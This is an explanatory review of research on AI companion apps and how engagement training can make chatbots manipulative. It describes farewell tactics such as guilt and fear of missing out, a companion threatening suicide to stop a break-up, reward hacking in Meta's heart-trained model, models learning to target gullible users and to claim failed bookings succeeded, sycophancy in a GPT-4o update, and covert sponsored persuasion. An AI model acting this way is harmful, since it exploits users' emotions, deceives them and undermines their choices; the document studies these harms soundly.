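Surveys of Replika users can't show whether the app creates attachment or attracts people who attach easily. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this by randomly assigning 2,028 British adults to versions of the same language model. The versions differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotions, claiming life experiences or showing an interest in the user.

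The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. They added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The model was warmest at λ = +1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could see that person's earlier chats.

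People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions became more attached than those who talked to the cold ones. On 100-point scales, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. They also scored 3 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by almost 9 points, a larger effect than the model's manner had, perhaps partly because personal conversations produce more advice to act on than policy debates.

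Attachment peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 would score about 0.3 on the same scale, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

Even without access to earlier chats, the relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised to people than the cold ones did. Dana may therefore feel that Wren knows her partly because Wren is warm.

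### Wanting, liking and dopamine

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but sadness at parting had grown. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between "liking" something and "wanting" it.

The researchers also followed individuals, and 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That percentage means little on its own, because sorting people by two noisy trends will put many of them in each group by chance. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who talked to a relationship-seeking version than among those who talked to a cold one, or one extra person in every 23. When people also discussed personal matters, as companion users usually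 do, the increase was about 9 points, or one in every 11.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people how sad they felt when conversations ended. Popular accounts often describe this kind of pull as a "dopamine loop", but the study didn't measure dopamine, and an ordinary fMRI scan couldn't have measured it directly. The distinction between wanting and liking does come from neuroscience. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine still showed signs of enjoying sugar but stopped seeking food.

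The loop theory also borrows from the finding that animals press a lever more persistently when it delivers food unpredictably, as a slot machine does with money. A companion that is always affectionate is predictable, so it fits this comparison poorly. One that is sometimes cold or jealous would fit better, but testing the idea would require randomly assigning users to steady or unpredictable affection. Kirk and colleagues varied how much warmth people received, not how predictable it was.

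### What happens when users say goodbye

A companion's influence is easiest to observe when the user has just said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of popular apps and a series of experiments on this moment. For the audit, the researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply.

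The team counted a reply as emotionally manipulative if it used at least one of six tactics, although whether every such reply deserves the name depends on how one defines manipulation:

- **Premature exit:** suggesting that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect:** implying that leaving will hurt the companion.
- **Pressure to respond:** demanding an explanation or an answer.
- **Fear of missing out:** hinting at something the user will miss.
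- **Restraint:** describing the user as unable to leave, for example by narrating a grab at the wrist.
- **Ignoring the goodbye:** carrying on as if the user had not sent it.

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, for an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of them. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

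The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps gave these replies even to users who were not yet attached. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users write many of the characters on such platforms, so the rates may partly reflect the personalities those users created. The audit could not show how the behaviour arose, and it may be due as much to training as to anyone's deliberate choice.

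To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a reply that used one of five tactics from the audit. They could leave at once by clicking a prominent button, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed |
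|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

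All five tactics kept people longer than a plain farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages in the strongest condition. People in that condition stayed about six times as long as those who received a plain farewell, or 82 seconds longer. The message ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone writes again after a plain farewell.

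The strongest reply also had a built-in advantage, because it said the companion wanted to tell people one more thing before they left but didn't say what. Anyone who wanted to hear it had to send another message. Premature exit, the most common tactic in the audit, was one of the weakest in the experiment, so the replies the apps use most don't seem to be the ones that best keep people in the conversation.

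### Curiosity, anger and good manners

The researchers asked participants how they felt on reading the reply, then used a mediation analysis to estimate which feelings could explain why they stayed. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply on messages, words and time. Anger was associated with more messages and words for all five tactics, but not with more time, perhaps because people sent a quick rebuke and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison between replies, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which people reported only after the conversation ended.

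The team also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some reassuring the chatbot or offering to come back later. Good manners may therefore keep people talking after they have decided to leave.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the researchers compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats before the goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after both, so this tactic does not depend on a relationship. But we can learn little from ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot about the effect of months with a companion, especially for tactics based on guilt, because people usually feel guilty about leaving someone they are close to. De Freitas predicts that attachment would make such appeals more effective, and suggests testing this with an experiment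 that first increases users' attachment.

These tactics can drive users away. Another 1,137 people read a goodbye to an imaginary companion app and the app's reply. Their average intention to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale, was 46 after a plain reply, 74 after the restraint reply and 70 after the emotional neglect reply. After the fear-of-missing-out reply it was 43, which was not significantly different from the score for the plain reply. A company could therefore use fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, with little visible backlash, although this is based on what people said about an app they had never used.

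De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation in the fear-of-missing-out replies. But participants in the experiment with the imaginary app rated every tactic as more manipulative than the plain reply, which suggests that people notice some of it. According to the 2026 summary of the research, seeing a reply as deliberately manipulative weakens the effect of curiosity. Teaching users to recognise these replies might therefore help, though the summary doesn't describe a test of such training.

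### Companions that resist a break-up

Ending a relationship is a bigger step than logging off for the night. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Some had used companion apps, and others general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

When one woman tried to leave a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off another AI relationship. After a farewell conversation with her companion, another user began to doubt her decision to delete the app. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion replied that it was afraid he would stop talking to it, and he immediately asked what was wrong.

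The experiments found no effect of guilt on people who had known a chatbot for 15 minutes, while several of the users Chen and Hiniker interviewed described feeling responsible for a companion they had known for months. Both findings would make sense if guilt only works on people who feel close to the chatbot. But Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and contacted some who had posted publicly about their relationships, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

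Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but they studied users' accounts and chat excerpts, not companies' decisions. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing that role. That doesn't excuse the company, which could have stopped any character from making such a threat.

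### Relief from loneliness

People also stay with companions because they find them comforting. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. According to De Freitas, who led the research, it also helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation, but the benefit did not grow.

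A longer comparison was less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. De Freitas points out that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

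Both results can be right. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student study, told 404 Media that people do feel better immediately after talking to a chatbot. Feeling less alone at 11:40 p.m. matters to Dana and gives her a reason to open the app again, even if she is just as lonely the next month.

Flourish shows that a companion can help people without pressing them to stay. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of the app among American students. De Freitas reports that the app improved students' wellbeing and made them feel more connected to their university, compared with students who received no app. This comparison can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of being offered help. Still, the app let users leave in all 200 of its audited farewells, which makes it a useful counterexample to the idea that a companion has to be needy to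 work well.

### Dependence and wellbeing over longer periods

Trials lasting several weeks have mostly found no large benefits or harms on average. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different conversation topics, and found no significant effects from either on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

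In the steering experiment, relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood slightly after a chat but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended up with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But the personal-matters group was no worse off than a separate group who had chatted only once, so the difference may mean that political chats did people some good. The comparison with the separate group was not randomised.

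In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) followed 183 people for 21 days and likewise found that a companion had no significant effect on social health or relationships.

A few weeks may be too short to show how companion use develops. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users and to use chatbots more for companionship later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

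Zhang and colleagues estimate how much of the link with wellbeing runs through time with other people by multiplying two associations, both in standard deviations:

−0.17 (chatbot use and time with people) × 0.14 (time with people and wellbeing) ≈ −0.02

If wellbeing follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.02 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't rule out that some users turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that.

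In another year-long study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults from four countries four times. Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use and loneliness each seemed to increase the other, but warned against calling this a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could be causing both. The average effects in these studies were small, but the effects on some people could be larger. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises research by Yuan and colleagues in which companion users described emotional support and a chance to practise social situations, while several signs of distress increased in their social media posts.

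### Who is most susceptible

Lonely people may not be the most susceptible to a companion's influence. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted more social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, while lonelier people were not. People who saw it as more humanlike also reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. Wanting more connection is different from lacking company, since many people who are busy with others all day still want more closeness.

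Lonely people may also have the most to gain. In the experiments on loneliness, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, people who were lonelier beforehand felt better after using the companion. But *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), citing earlier research, warns that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly for people with little support from others. Users with close friends have someone who can notice when a companion takes up too much of their time.

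Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it, though the study could not show which came first. People can also come to use a chatbot for companionship without having sought it. Zhang and colleagues found that heavy use predicted later companionship use, even after accounting for whether people had originally come for companionship.

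Minors are probably at greater risk, but there is little experimental evidence about them because the trials and farewell experiments above involved adults. De Freitas argues that adolescents are vulnerable because their sensitivity to social cues develops faster than their impulse control, and that older people may be vulnerable if they have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Some may have had nobody suitable to talk to.

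The worst outcomes are too rare for a trial of a few hundred people to detect, so an average effect near zero doesn't rule out serious harm to a few users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court determined what part the chatbot had played. A case like this also can't show how often attachment becomes dangerous.

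### Buying and believing within a relationship

The steering experiment comes closest to showing a change of belief within a relationship. After a month with relationship-seeking AI, people's belief that AI systems are really conscious was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than that of people who had talked to cold versions. A single conversation had no such effect. But nobody had asked the model to change this belief, and a chatbot that talks about its own feelings gives people some evidence for it, however weak. A month with a warm companion might not make people any more likely to accept its opinion on taxes or vitamins.

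Relationship-seeking AI also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. That is a form of consumer demand for the companion itself, not for another company's product. Chen and Hiniker's interviews contain a more direct link to spending. One user said that her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and that she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more. This is one person's account, and she was paying to continue the relationship.

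None of these studies measured whether people buy what their companion recommends, or whether a companion they are attached to can change their views on an unrelated subject. The eight-week political experiment used an ordinary chatbot, so it didn't test this either. Researchers could test the effect on purchases directly by recruiting volunteers who have used a companion for months and sending them all the same product recommendation. Half would receive it from their own companion and half from an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers would count the purchases in each group. Dana, for example, would get the link to the pillow spray from either Wren or a shop's chatbot she had never used, in the same words.

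## How training for engagement can produce manipulation

A companion can learn manipulative farewells without anyone scripting them. A company can measure which replies keep people talking and train its model to produce more of them, and if guilt keeps people talking, the model can learn to use it. Experiments in live apps show that optimising for users' reactions changes how chatbots behave and how many people come back. The most alarming results, in which a model learns to exploit susceptible users, come from simulations.

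### Training on a reward

A chat model usually goes through three stages of training. It first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text (pre-training), then learns to imitate example replies written by people or other models (supervised fine-tuning). In the last stage, developers train it on a reward, a number that scores each reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines this stage, which works roughly as follows:

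1. The model receives a message and writes one or more candidate replies.
2. Software scores each reply. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict a human reaction such as a thumbs-up or another message.
3. The software adjusts the chat model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies and less likely to write low-scoring ones.
4. The process repeats with new messages, often thousands of times.

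Developers commonly write the goal of this training as:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and r is the reward. E means the average over many conversations and replies. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model, π, has drifted from the original, π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without this penalty, a model can end up writing strange text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The user's interests affect the result only if r measures them.

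Suppose Dana tells Wren that she should go to bed. The original model sends a kind goodbye 95% of the time, and 5% of the time it says that Wren will be lonely without her. The company rewards only the number of seconds she stays. In the farewell experiment, people stayed 16 seconds after a plain goodbye and 42 seconds after a reply implying that leaving would hurt the companion. If Dana behaves like them, the best policy under the formula is:

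new odds of guilt = old odds × e^((42 − 16) / β)

The old odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. With β = 10, the new odds are 0.053 × e^2.6, or about 0.71, so Wren now uses guilt 41% of the time. The penalty makes a large difference:

| β (price of drifting) | Share of guilt-inducing goodbyes after training |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 5 | 91% |

Nobody asked the model to induce guilt, but it had a slight tendency to do so, perhaps learned from novels in which lovers part badly, and a difference of 26 seconds was enough to strengthen that tendency. If the company had also deducted 30 points from the guilt-inducing reply because people regretted staying up, it would have scored 12 against the kind reply's 16, and with β = 10 its share would have fallen to about 3%.

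A different measure of engagement might also have favoured the kind goodbye. People who read guilt-inducing replies from a fictional app said they would be more likely to stop using it, so a company that trained its chatbot to increase return visits a month later could remove the tactic.

### Chai's experiments on retention

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early test of this approach in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The team used GPT-J, a now very outdated model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

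As a shortcut, they left the chatbot unchanged, had it write four replies to each message, and used a reward model to choose which one to send. Selection alone can make a rare habit more common. If each of Wren's replies has a 5% chance of using guilt, the chance that at least one of four uses it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A selector that always picked the reply likely to keep Dana in the conversation longest would send the guilt-inducing one every time it appeared.

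Chai's reward models learned from the app's own conversation records, without anyone labelling replies by hand. One predicted whether the user would keep talking. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and a third predicted whether both would happen. The researchers assigned separate groups of new users to each version and followed them for 30 days. The results are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

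| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of ordinary users were still active on day 30, a 30.3% improvement would raise that to about 13%. Choosing replies that users accepted barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure manipulation or wellbeing, so the extra users may have stayed because the chatbot wrote better stories or because it made leaving harder.

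A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), measured engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. Yet among the audited apps that used manipulative farewells, Chai used them least. The company may have changed its methods in the meantime, but a stated aim of keeping users is a poor guide to how often an app will use manipulative farewells.

### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

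Meta later ran a larger experiment with real users that did adjust the model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama to earn heart emojis, which users of the Meta AI chatbot gave to about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and penalized drift.

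In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, or about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The largest gains came in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. But that version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for a version that gave hearts less weight.

The model also began ending conversations for no reason. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the ordinary version to 2.0% with some weight on hearts and 2.8% with more weight. Both versions trained with weight on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

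Here, training on users' reactions made the companion the opposite of clingy, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a chat. A reward for continued conversation would favour different behaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This may be because people who are in love talk more. But a reward model trained to predict long conversations learns from correlations, so it could favour declarations of love whether or not they cause people to stay.

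### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could learn to treat susceptible users differently from other users. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

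The researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model received a short background on each user, and the backgrounds of this 2% suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. It learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose a model that encourages all of its 100 users gains approval from two and loses it from 98. If it encourages only those two, it gains their approval without losing the others'. Training therefore favours targeting whenever the model can tell the groups apart. The users didn't have to be described as gullible, because other differences between the groups worked too. A companion's user model could easily contain such clues. Wren's notes already record that Dana tends to follow personal suggestions and skip over statistics.

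This behaviour is hard to find by testing. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who tries 50 randomly chosen user profiles has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing all of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted this 2%.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases. But in a booking scenario where the unfiltered chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, the filtered one learned to talk people out of their trips.

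The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harm, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward it. The models it tested are also far behind current ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern when models competed for simulated customers. Training that increased sales by 6.3% also increased deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These studies show that the training method can produce targeted manipulation or deception, but not that it has done so in a commercial companion.

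### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest case of unwanted social behaviour in a widely used product involved sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

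OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in most tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

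Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to that report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled the team after tests showed that users kept coming back.

Recent research suggests that much of the sycophancy in AI models appears before they are trained on users' approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating people's feelings and accepting their version of events, the models' average score rose from 47% after pre-training to 78% after they had learned to imitate example replies, and was still 78% at the end of training. Later training mattered in some cases.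 One model's agreement with users' political and other opinions rose by another 14 points, although most of that increase came after the stage that used people's preferences.

People's preferences for agreement also seem fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. People chose the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, and the two were equally agreeable in the other 52%. The preference was much stronger when a user made an unjustified moral claim, with a gap of 23 points instead of 9. In two other collections of votes, the gap for such claims was small or slightly reversed.

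These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account. A model that already flatters people needs only a small push to become much worse, and training can amplify a slight preference, as it did with Dana's 26 seconds. But the three open models were not trained on live ratings from a consumer app, so we can't tell from them how much OpenAI's thumbs-up signal contributed.

Companions have other features that encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving 14 models a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised models' error rates by about 8 points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user had stated a mistaken belief. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found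 that emotional context also increases sycophancy. A developer who wanted only a kind companion with a good memory could therefore end up with a sycophantic one, even without rewarding engagement.

### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophancy affects users. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

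In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a version that disapproved of their actions, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

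The study had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked people whether they would return but didn't check whether they did. Even so, if people prefer flattery, a company that trains on ratings or return visits will tend to reward it.

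In a separate experiment with written scenarios, a warm, humanlike style did not change how much flattery affected people's judgement. Making Wren sound less affectionate therefore might not help Dana if it still agreed with everything she said. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't protect them either, although they trusted it less than advice they were told came from a human.

### Did anyone intend it?

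A manipulative reply can come from deliberate design, an instruction in the prompt, a side effect of training, or imitation of human dialogue. Many users already have a theory. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many saw ChatGPT's sycophancy as a deliberate business decision, while others blamed training, human data or users themselves. The replies alone can't settle the matter, because a guilt-inducing goodbye looks the same whatever caused it. Better evidence would come from inside the company:

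| Possible origin | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Documents in which staff ask for the behaviour, or keep it because it improves retention |
| Prompt instruction | An instruction that calls for the behaviour, which stops when someone removes only that instruction |
| Side effect of training | A rise in the behaviour during reward training, especially when the reward has more weight |
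| Imitation of human dialogue | The same behaviour before any reward training |

Meta's "bye" replies are strong evidence of a side effect, because they became more common as the weight on hearts increased. Yang and colleagues could look for imitation because the developers of their three models had released versions from each stage of training. To allow the same check on a commercial companion, its developer would need to provide access to those versions and to any software that chooses between replies. In Chai's experiment, the reward model was separate from the chatbot, so someone who examined only the chatbot would have missed it.

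A model's own explanation is weak evidence of why it gave an answer. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Researchers have also found that such written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

The GPT-4o update shows that more than one explanation can be true. OpenAI described the model's sycophancy as a side effect of training, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the company's published rules prohibited sycophancy. But an article reposted on The Mail Archive quotes a leaked prompt that told the model to "match the user's vibe", which suggests that instructions contributed. OpenAI reduced much of the problem by changing the prompt before restoring the old model. That doesn't prove the old prompt was the cause, since a new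 instruction can also suppress a habit learned in training. OpenAI deliberately released the update, but wanting a popular model is different from wanting one that fuels people's anger.

A company can also deliberately keep a behaviour that training produced by accident. For example, engineers might discover that training caused Wren's guilt-inducing goodbyes, and managers might keep them because people stay longer. Whether influence must be intentional to count as manipulation is a philosophical question, but internal messages and test results could show what the company knew.

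### Checking what companies say they optimise

Chai's researchers called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. OpenAI, by contrast, says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

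In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It may show that, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them. Return visits are also a form of engagement, so a company can ignore session length and still optimise for engagement. Tracking return visits doesn't necessarily mean training on them, but it can influence which version the company releases.

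Outsiders can check some of this, such as how often ChatGPT tries to prolong a goodbye and whether the break reminders appear. They can't see how much weight each reward has or which results led managers to release an update. The public knows about the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update because OpenAI chose to disclose it after the update went wrong.

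## Steering purchases and decisions inside a conversation

A company can make a chatbot sell by instructing it to promote certain products, without training it on users' reactions. When researchers did this with five leading models, most shoppers chose a sponsored product, and few noticed the promotion. ChatGPT's ads, by contrast, are labelled and appear below the reply. There is much less evidence that placing a product in a chat without arguing for it changes what people choose. None of the experiments tested a companion that people had known for months.

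### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

The most direct evidence comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In early 2026, researchers at Princeton University asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so on average these were no better or worse than the rest.

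Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four were chatbots, which ran on one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The choice of model made no significant difference to the results, but the chatbot's instructions did:

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
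|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted. The detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

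Random choice would give 20% in the middle column. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot added only 4.4 percentage points, not a statistically significant difference. The large increase came from telling the model to persuade.

Suppose 100 people use each version. With the search engine, 22 choose a sponsored book, and with the persuasive chatbot, 61 do. Only 22 of the persuasive chatbot's users report noticing any promotion, and about 18 can identify the right books. Even if all 22 were among the 61, the other 39 chose a sponsored book without noticing any promotion, though some of them would have picked it anyway. When the chatbot hides its intent, 41 people choose a sponsored book and about 15 notice promotion. Hiding the intent therefore reduces sponsored choices by about a third and the detection score by almost half.

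Labels and an advance warning reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors of the two figures suggest that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, on new participants, so the comparison was not strictly randomised. Labels may well help a little, but most people still chose a sponsored book after being warned that the chatbot would promote some books.

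### Casting doubt on the alternatives

The openly persuasive version of the chatbot also described sponsored books differently from other books. It used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. It was more likely to give the other books caveats or warnings (by 55 points) or a flat, perfunctory description (by 42 points). Outright false claims were rare.

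Underselling the alternatives predicted success better than praise did. When a chatbot used caveats only for the unsponsored books, people were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored one, after accounting for its other tactics. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personalisation. Praise had no significant association with people's choices, but this doesn't show that praise is useless, because the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book and left few conversations without praise to compare. The chatbots also chose their own tactics, and may have added more caveats about the other books when a reader was already losing interest in them.

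Wren could sell the gummies this way without saying much about them. It could tell Dana that a regular bedtime takes weeks to help and that doctors rarely have appointments available soon. Both statements might be true, so someone checking the conversation for false claims would find none.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. The researchers conclude that the persuasive chatbots genuinely convinced people, because those who didn't want their book would have taken the money.

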